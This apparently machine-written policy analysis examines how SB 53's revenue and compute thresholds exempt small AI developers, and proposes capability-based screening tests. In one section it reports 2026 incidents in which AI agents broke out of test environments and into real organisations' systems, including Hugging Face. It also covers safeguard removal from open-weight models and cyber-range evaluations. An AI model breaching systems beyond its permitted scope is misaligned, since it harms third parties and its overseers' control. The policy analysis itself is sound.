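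Large companies can also afford to comply. Compliance, like chemical testing, costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to write a framework, test the models and report the results. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million and 100% for the invented start-up, although the $400 million from its investors would help cover the cost.

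If small developers had to pay the same costs, the law could protect established companies from competition. *More on SB 53*, which criticises the law, accepts this as a practical reason for the exemption. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from a state. He was talking about AI and online safety rules more broadly, and most small businesses will never train a model anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. The argument applies much better to a rule for all AI developers than to one for start-ups that can spend over $100 million on a single model.

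### Firms just below the line

The main objection to the revenue threshold is that a developer's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. As *More on SB 53* puts it, a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". It also argues that the risks are small and that the law isn't worth its cost for anyone, so it is criticizing the law's inconsistency rather than asking for more regulation. But the objection is hard to answer for someone who does take the risks seriously, because a developer below the threshold may have a model as capable as a larger developer's and fewer people working on safety.

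Shavell's judgment-proof problem makes the exemption look worse. A catastrophe under SB 53 can cause more than $1 billion of damage, but the start-up could lose at most the $400 million it has raised and whatever its business is worth. The exemption therefore means that the developers with no duty to assess risks may also have less financial incentive to do so voluntarily.

Using last year's revenue also delays the heavier duties. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 is not a large frontier developer until 2028. It could release several powerful models in 2027 and publish only the basic facts about them. Chemical rules don't have this delay, because a plant must comply once the chemicals are on site.

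Any sharp threshold can also give companies a reason to stay below it. *More on SB 53* mentions French firms that avoid growing past 50 employees because extra rules apply there. Suppose a developer with $490 million in revenue could make a $2 million profit on a $20 million contract. If crossing the $500 million threshold brought heavier duties that cost $5 million a year, the developer would lose money by taking the contract. This is probably a minor problem in frontier AI, where companies hope to grow quickly. A developer whose revenue doubles every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in about four months, and it is unlikely to give up that growth to avoid writing a safety framework.

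Outsourcing could matter more. The newsletter points out that thresholds can favour large buyers who pay smaller, exempt companies to do the regulated work. A bank with billions in revenue could hire a start-up to train a model, and the bank's revenue would not count towards the threshold unless the bank controlled the start-up. SB 53 covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which might include the bank, but the definition also refers to the computing power that person used. The arrangement would resemble Clearon's drying contract with Optima Belle.

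The revenue threshold can also cover companies it wasn't aimed at. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including retailers, hospital systems and banks. Any of them would have the full set of duties if it trained its own frontier model. Nearly all will license one instead, so the law is unlikely to burden many of them.

The compute threshold leaves some developers with no duties at all. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 passed, although American government tests had found them much easier to hijack or trick than comparable American models. Better training methods could also bring more capable models under the threshold. California's Department of Technology must consider such developments when it recommends changes to the definitions,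 and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a failed Utah bill used the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, so a change in California could influence other states.

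## Could a developer below the thresholds cause a catastrophe?

A developer below the thresholds could plausibly cause a catastrophe, most easily with a model that someone else had trained and published. By late 2026 anyone could download models about as capable as the best closed ones from four to eight months earlier. Training such a model from scratch is getting cheaper but still costs millions of dollars. Specialised biology models can cost less to train, though turning their output into something dangerous takes laboratory skill. Nobody has documented a catastrophe by any of these routes, and the known serious AI incidents of 2026 mostly involved the largest developers.

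### Training a capable model cheaply

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / r²

in two years. Published estimates of r run from about 3 to 16 and beyond, which makes an enormous difference:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in two years | Cost of the training run | Time until it takes under 10²⁵ operations |
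|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about $15 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about $4 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | about $0.5 million | 10 months |

The costs start from the earlier estimate of $140 million for a run at the American threshold and assume that chips still rent for $2 an hour. The last column shows when the same model would drop below the European threshold. If the compute needed to train it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a start-up would still need serious investors to pay for the run in 2028. If it falls by a factor of 16, a university department with a good grant could pay for it.

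The full cost would be higher, because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. It would also need to know the newer methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Even then, in 2028 it would only have the equivalent of a 2026 model. That lag matters more for cyberattacks than for pathogens. Software companies can fix the flaws that a 2026 model can find, so the model gradually becomes less useful to an attacker, but its advice on growing a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way.

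A company can already build a strong model with modest revenue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will reach

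$105 million × 2³ = $840 million

in 2028, so the heavier duties would start in 2029, even if Z.ai trained a model above 10²⁶ operations tomorrow and California could enforce its law in Beijing. Z.ai is a small company only by revenue, though. Investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it has far more to lose than T2's owners did.

### Why the efficiency estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure how quickly the leading developers improve their methods or how quickly everyone else learns to reproduce an existing capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, calls the second rate catch-up progress, and it is more relevant to small developers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median rate of 16 times a year and forecasts 20 times for the following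 year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. On that forecast, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now could take anywhere from 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁵ a year later.

The lower estimates agree more closely than the evidence probably justifies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said about 4-fold but called that a guess.

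The data are also thin. The figure of 6 times comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many different tests on a common scale. When its authors instead compared models directly, they got anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered this method quite unreliable. It's easy to see why. Suppose a company releases a model that matches another from the previous month with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, this would be an improvement of

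5¹² ≈ 244 million times

when the older model may simply have been wasteful. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought rates of 16 to 26 times a year reasonable, or slightly high, as the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. That is a narrower claim than saying that the model is equally useful at everything.

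These comparisons can make the estimate of r too low or too high. If the companies with the most computers also have the best methods, a researcher may credit the computers with gains that came from the methods, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if companies with fewer computers have the best methods.

The gains may depend on scale as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that methods improved by about 3,360 times over a decade, where earlier work by Ho and colleagues had put it at 22,000. Spread evenly, the two figures are closer than they look:

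3,360^(1/10) ≈ 2.3

22,000^(1/10) ≈ 2.7

For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, however, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer using 10²⁴ operations works at a hundred million times that scale. A better reason to doubt the fast estimates is that 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use, and nobody can count on another change that large.

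Finally, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data rather than algorithms, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten. One way to get better data is to train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. A small developer that relies on distillation can train cheaply only after someone else has paid to train the stronger model, so its costs may fall quickly while it always stays behind.

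Even the slowest of these rates is a problem for a fixed threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. But the compute used for the largest models has been doubling about every six months, which gives regulators a reason to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold to 10²⁶. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also leave out more of the models trained with less compute.

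### Modifying or running an open-weight model

A small firm can avoid nearly all of these costs by downloading a model. It then has a capable system without having trained anything, and the fine-tuning example in the previous section used about 1/240,000 of the compute that counts under American law. Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of

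2,800 GB / 80 GB = 35

H100 chips, which would cost $70 an hour at the price used above.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, has some of the best evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best models released four months before it.

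The other kind was a "cyber range", a simulated company network where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The main one had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing.

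Other groups get broadly similar answers. Epoch AI compares models' general ability using an index that combines many tests, and Alexander Barry and a colleague there built a version for cyber skills. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the V4 result.

| Tester | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
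|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
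| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The true lags could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers train their models with the public tests in mind. That would make Epoch's four-month lag nearly eight months. But AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

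A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the older model is at a particular job. In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared an OpenAI model, available only to approved security teams, with a DeepSeek model that anyone could download. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED article, the OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives in two simulated networks and DeepSeek 73%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21. But each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model.

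The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer loses these options once it publishes the weights. The refusals built into the model offer only a little protection. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, but it never refused in ten longer exercises that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although CAISI measured how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove the refusals.

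There is less evidence about actual harm. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is only one step in a real attack. To use one of these exploits, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

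Lambert, who writes about open models, made the best case that people exaggerate the danger. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted access to it, some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got something similar. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 reached that level a few months later, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. "Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders also use these models to look for flaws, and more disclosures can mean that they are succeeding.

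### Narrow models in biology

A specialised biology model can fall outside the law on both size and type, as the invented university spin-off did. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is a real example. It learns from DNA sequences in roughly the way a language model learns from text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the usual formula took

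6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

operations. That is about 1/45 of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. On the same assumptions as before, the run would have cost about $3 million. The weights are public.

*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes using models from this family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far that a model far below the thresholds can help create something biologically new. However, these viruses cannot infect people, their genomes are tiny and unusually well understood, and the team had an expert laboratory to find the designs that worked. The result shows that models can design a simple virus, but it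 remains unclear how much harder it would be to design a dangerous one.

To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) found that further training could restore some of the ability they had meant to remove. Leaving data out still adds work for anyone who wants to misuse a model, but a developer who releases the weights can't stop others from undoing some of the effect.

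Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on computers. Some screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the suppliers on an update, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Defenders found and largely fixed the weakness before anyone is known to have used it, which is encouraging. But screening helps only when the supplier does it, and nobody made the altered proteins to see which would have been harmful.

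On this evidence, a narrow model could help a skilled and well-equipped group more than it could help an amateur. Few small AI companies have both a reason and the means to build a weapon, so the more realistic worry is that one of them publishes a model and somebody else misuses it. A company that sells protein designs for medicine may never test whether its model could be misused this way, just as T2 never tested what its solvent would do above 390°F.

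### Is a few months' warning enough?

Supporters of rules for only the largest developers can accept most of this and still argue that reports from those developers give everyone else time to prepare. On this view, the time open models take to catch up is what AISI calls preparation time.

The argument works fairly well for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to 13 large American companies so that they could look for flaws in their own software before others had a comparable tool. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a study compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The 13 each disclosed about 36 extra flaws per month, on a base of 29. But Anthropic chose the companies, and they may have been improving faster anyway. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though that is still a lot of flaws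 for a few months' work.

But after a flaw is found, someone has to fix it and every user has to install the fix. Papadatos, a critic of open release, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The 13 companies with early access are among the organisations best able to defend themselves. A small town's water company doesn't get an early copy of the model, and it may need years to replace an old control system.

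The most recent results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, this one had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the typical successful run with the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

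OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could match it between January and April 2027. That lag doesn't give a hospital much time to prepare, and it is shorter than the year between California's reviews of its definitions.

One reason to expect a longer wait is that AISI's test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Another reason is that open models tend to fall further behind when a closed model makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend, and AISI warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat such jumps. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that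 month and found it well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

These lags run from the date a company released its closed model. The authorities get some weeks or months of extra warning if the company tells them what the model can do while still testing it, but not if it uses the model internally and tells nobody.

The argument is weaker for biology. Nobody has measured a comparable lag there, and AISI says its cyber results cannot be applied to other capabilities. Defences such as vaccines and compulsory screening of DNA orders take years rather than months to put in place. If the dangerous capability appears in a specialised model like Evo 2, the largest language-model companies may not reach it first, and then rules for them would provide no warning.

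### The incidents of 2026

The year's best-documented AI incidents came from leading developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. About a week after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, which is a benefit of open models that comparisons of lag leave out.

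Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but someone had misconfigured them.

Agents from Google and Meta were also involved in serious incidents during the year, and some of the incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a small contractor. When a developer hires an outside tester, the developer normally knows the model best, while the tester controls the network the model runs in. Either can let the model out of that network by misunderstanding what the other has done, much as Clearon and Optima Belle misunderstood each other about the bleaching powder.

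California's law was already in force. OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more than $500 million in 2025, so they owed the full set of duties, including publishing a framework for controlling their models. But the breaches may not have counted as "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

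A company that only tests other people's models is not a frontier developer, so the same law gives it no duties, even while it runs some of the most capable models. Computer-crime law applies to everyone, but it generally depends on intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. For the big developers, as for MFG Chemical, falling outside the rules wasn't the main problem.

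Very few serious incidents have been publicly traced to a small developer's model, which is evidence against the idea that small developers are already causing most of the harm. Large developers run far more agents, give them harder tasks and have the most capable models, so it makes sense that they have had the most spectacular accidents.

The public record of AI incidents is weak evidence that small developers are safe, because it is most complete for the companies that already have to report the most. American chemical accident records have a similar gap, since they leave out plants that never had to file. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of what their agents do, and outside investigators and journalists watch them closely. A ten-person firm might not notice that its agent had broken into something. If a criminal runs a modified open-weight model on rented computers, no developer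 has a record of it, and the victim may never learn which model was used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't name a model or developer for any of them.

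## Which remedies from chemical safety would work for small AI developers?

The most promising remedy is to test models cheaply for dangerous capabilities before release, and to place heavier duties only on developers whose models have them. Wider incident reporting and clearer agreements about outside testing would also cost little. Compulsory insurance is harder to recommend, because nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to set a fair premium.

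Chemical regulation is a reasonable place to look for ideas. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) compared US federal agencies on measures such as how many restrictions they impose and how often their rules require risk assessments. EPA, which runs the RMP, scored about twice as high as the next agency. However, some measures only counted words in regulations, and the paper presented the ranking as a list of agencies worth studying, not as an endorsement.

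### How AI developers differ from chemical plants

A chemical reactor's danger doesn't depend on its owner's wealth, and T2 could afford a used one. An AI model's capability does depend partly on money, because training a leading model from scratch is expensive. A compute threshold therefore makes more sense for AI than a minimum number of employees would for chemical plants. But this link is weakening. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a training run with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A firm that downloads an open-weight model needs hardly any money.

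Testing is also less settled in AI than in chemistry. Chemists know how to test for a runaway reaction, and the investigators found the one at T2 by heating about 50 grams of material in a sealed cell. AI developers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter, and a model's score can depend on how long the tester lets it work.

An inspector could have ended the danger at T2 by closing its plant, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied it. Checking a model before release is therefore even more valuable than checking a chemical plant before its first full-scale batch. A regulator can download a published model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download it too.

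### Triggers based on measured capability

A capability trigger applies duties to a model based on what it can do in a test rather than what it cost to train. It resembles the Chemical Safety Board's idea of regulating any mixture that releases more than a certain amount of heat, whether or not its chemicals are listed.

The large developers already have their own triggers, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found them hard to compare. OpenAI had two levels of dangerous cyber capability, Google DeepMind had one, and Anthropic had dropped the category from its policy. The paper proposed a common minimum that any company could exceed, and a shared way to measure it.

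For cyberattacks, they suggest using AISI's simulated company network with 32 steps. A model would need extra safeguards once it could sometimes complete the whole attack, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had done so:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
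| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished the attack three times as often, so the average would be a poor trigger. Raising the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore avoid the trigger by stopping each attempt early, unless the rule fixed the number of tokens. An attacker could still use more tokens than the test allows.

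Anterola and colleagues did not want one lucky attempt to decide whether a model crosses the threshold. They therefore require the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a range of about 0.3% to 45%. Requiring the lower end to be above 1% would fix this, because a model given ten attempts would then have to succeed at least twice.

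Bad luck for the public is just as possible. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

chance of failing all ten attempts. With thirty attempts, the chance falls to 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, thirty attempts would cost

30 × 100 × $5 = $15,000

plus the tester's time. That is far less than the $125,000 the Chemical Safety Board spent on testing T2's recipe.

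The other two areas that Anterola and colleagues studied are less useful for small developers. In biology, they found too little evidence to justify any particular number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they would look for a model that breaks the trend in AI progress, which a developer several months behind the leaders will rarely have.

They also argue that the right safeguards depend on who can use the model. For each kind of attack, they calculate

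expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and multiply the extra harm from AI by a factor for the method of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, less if the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 if it publishes the weights. On this view, a small developer that publishes a model may need stricter safeguards than a large one that keeps an equally capable model private.

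The dollar figures in this calculation are much less reliable than the idea. On the researchers' central assumptions, a developer would have to cut access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would cause about

$1 billion / 0.015 ≈ $67 billion

of extra harm a year. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which they acknowledge. Their trigger does not depend on the figure, since it rests on the jump from never completing an attack to sometimes completing one.

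### How can a regulator know which models to test?

A rule that applies only to models with certain capabilities is circular. A regulator has to test a model to know whether the rule applies, but the developer has no duty to allow a test until it does. The Chemical Safety Board's idea of making companies evaluate their own reactions had the same problem.

The way out is to separate the duty to test from the duties that follow a bad result. Facts that a developer knows before training can decide who has to run a short screening test. For example, a law could require one for:

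- a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, which costs about $1.4 million at the price used earlier
- a model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²² operations, or about $14,000
- a modified version of an open-weight model, if the original developer had not already tested what such modifications could do

A model that passed would need only a short record of the test, while one that failed would come under the heavier duties, whatever the developer's revenue. These numbers are only illustrations, but the rule would now apply in some form to all three invented developers. The start-up would have to run the cyber test, and the second criterion would cover the biology laboratory.

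The third criterion puts most of the work on the original developer, which usually has more money than the firms that modify its model. One precedent is OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that OpenAI let outsiders criticise this assessment, part of which examined whether fine-tuning could increase the model's dangerous capabilities. If every developer of a capable open-weight model published results from such an assessment, the ten-person fine-tuning firm could rely on them instead of repeating the tests.

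Another option is to compare models with each other. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, judged by a broad set of tests. That would include the leading open-weight models, which trail by roughly four to eight months. It would also keep up with better training methods without anyone revising a numerical threshold. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the definition once it was more than a year behind, even though it would be just as dangerous. A fixed test is better for hazards that don't fade as defences improve. Brundage and colleagues also note that a specialised model can be dangerous while doing badly on general tests, and suggest separate triggers for particular risks.

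One objection that start-ups raised to SB 1047 is a good reason to test models' capabilities directly. In 2024, more than 140 machine-learning start-ups signed a letter from the investment firm Y Combinator opposing the bill. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the letter called the compute threshold arbitrary and warned that it might not capture a future model's capabilities or risks.

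The more serious objection is that testing could stop small firms from launching products. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen to start-ups that can't manage even a basic audit. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If 100 smaller developers each released three models a year, and a screening test took a specialist two weeks, the 300 tests would take 600 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time people. If each model needed a full audit taking 40 specialist-weeks, the work would need about 260 people, which might be most of the profession. It is therefore realistic to screen every developer's models, but not to fully audit them all.

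Some small developers would still need help with the cost. The invented biology laboratory spent only about $17,000 on training, so even a $15,000 test would nearly double that cost. A government testing body could do these tests for free. It could also grant quick exemptions, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to correct triggers that cover harmless systems.

Biology has no agreed test yet, so the first version would have to be closer to a hazard study. The laboratory could report whether its training data included viruses that infect people, whether further training could restore anything left out, and who would get the weights. These questions are less precise than a score, but questions at about this level of detail would have helped T2's owners.

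### A light lower tier for smaller developers

SB 53 already places light duties on frontier developers with less revenue, but they do not have to state in their basic report whether they tested for dangerous capabilities. This lower tier should require one more page listing what the developer tested for, how it tested, what it found and who can use the model. Developers below the compute threshold that had to run the screening test would file the same page.

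If this took an engineer a month and cost $25,000, the total with the cyber test would be about $40,000, or 0.8% of the hypothetical start-up's revenue. Under the earlier assumptions, the full set of duties would cost 100% of its revenue.

Of the 2026 proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to these remedies, because its lowest tier has no minimum revenue and includes risk assessments. It requires the official who sets the thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but puzzlingly lets the official only increase the thresholds, not lower them. SB 1047 had a similar flaw, since a state agency could have changed its compute threshold but could not have lowered its $100 million cost threshold. Replacing the word "increase" with "adjust" in the FRONTIER Act would let the official lower the thresholds if smaller developers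 became more dangerous.

Some people in the technology industry oppose any move in this direction. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He said it treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

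Sacks's description is hard to reconcile with the policy behind the draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic's framework, published in June, covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If the bill has the same limits, it would cover hardly any start-ups. If a training run of 10²⁵ operations were enough to bring a developer under the bill, Sacks would have a point, because such a run costs about $14 million today and will get cheaper. The answer would be to keep the duties at that level very light.

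Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the same draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model's suspension, and a federal judge would have to order it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft, by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

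This argument is mostly about the largest companies, but it also matters for small ones that publish their models. No judge can suspend a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so an emergency power is useful only if the government hears about the danger before publication. The developer could provide that warning by filing a report before release.

The lower tier would achieve little if nobody checked the reports. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the existing law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. All three are less likely to help at a company with 15 employees, which few journalists follow. Official testers could instead repeat the tests on a random tenth of the models, or 30 a year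 in the example above. This would give developers a reason to test honestly, much as random inspections seem to have made Californian employers more careful.

### A general duty of care

A general duty would cover models that fall below every threshold. The United States already has one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including AI developers, must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

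The existing duty has several weaknesses, most of them worse for small developers. A victim has to connect the harm to a particular developer, but someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A court may excuse the developer if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Cases can take years, and a developer cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one.

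Lawmakers could make the duty more specific by requiring anyone who releases a model to take reasonable steps beforehand to find out whether it could help cause severe harm. A regulator would publish a short guide to those steps for different kinds of developer, such as fine-tuning firms and biology laboratories. Even a voluntary guide could have legal force, because courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A few officials could write the guide, and most small firms could probably follow it in a few days.

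A duty has little effect on a firm that has never heard of it, and the general duty clauses in chemical safety did not prevent the accident at T2. Small AI developers are easier to reach because many open-weight models are released through a few hosting sites. Those sites could show the guide to anyone uploading a model and ask whether they had followed it.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes the argument against SB 1047 that fear of liability could stop open-source developers from sharing models. A vague duty would increase that fear, because a volunteer could not know how much testing a court would expect. The guide would help, especially if the law protected people who had followed it in good faith.

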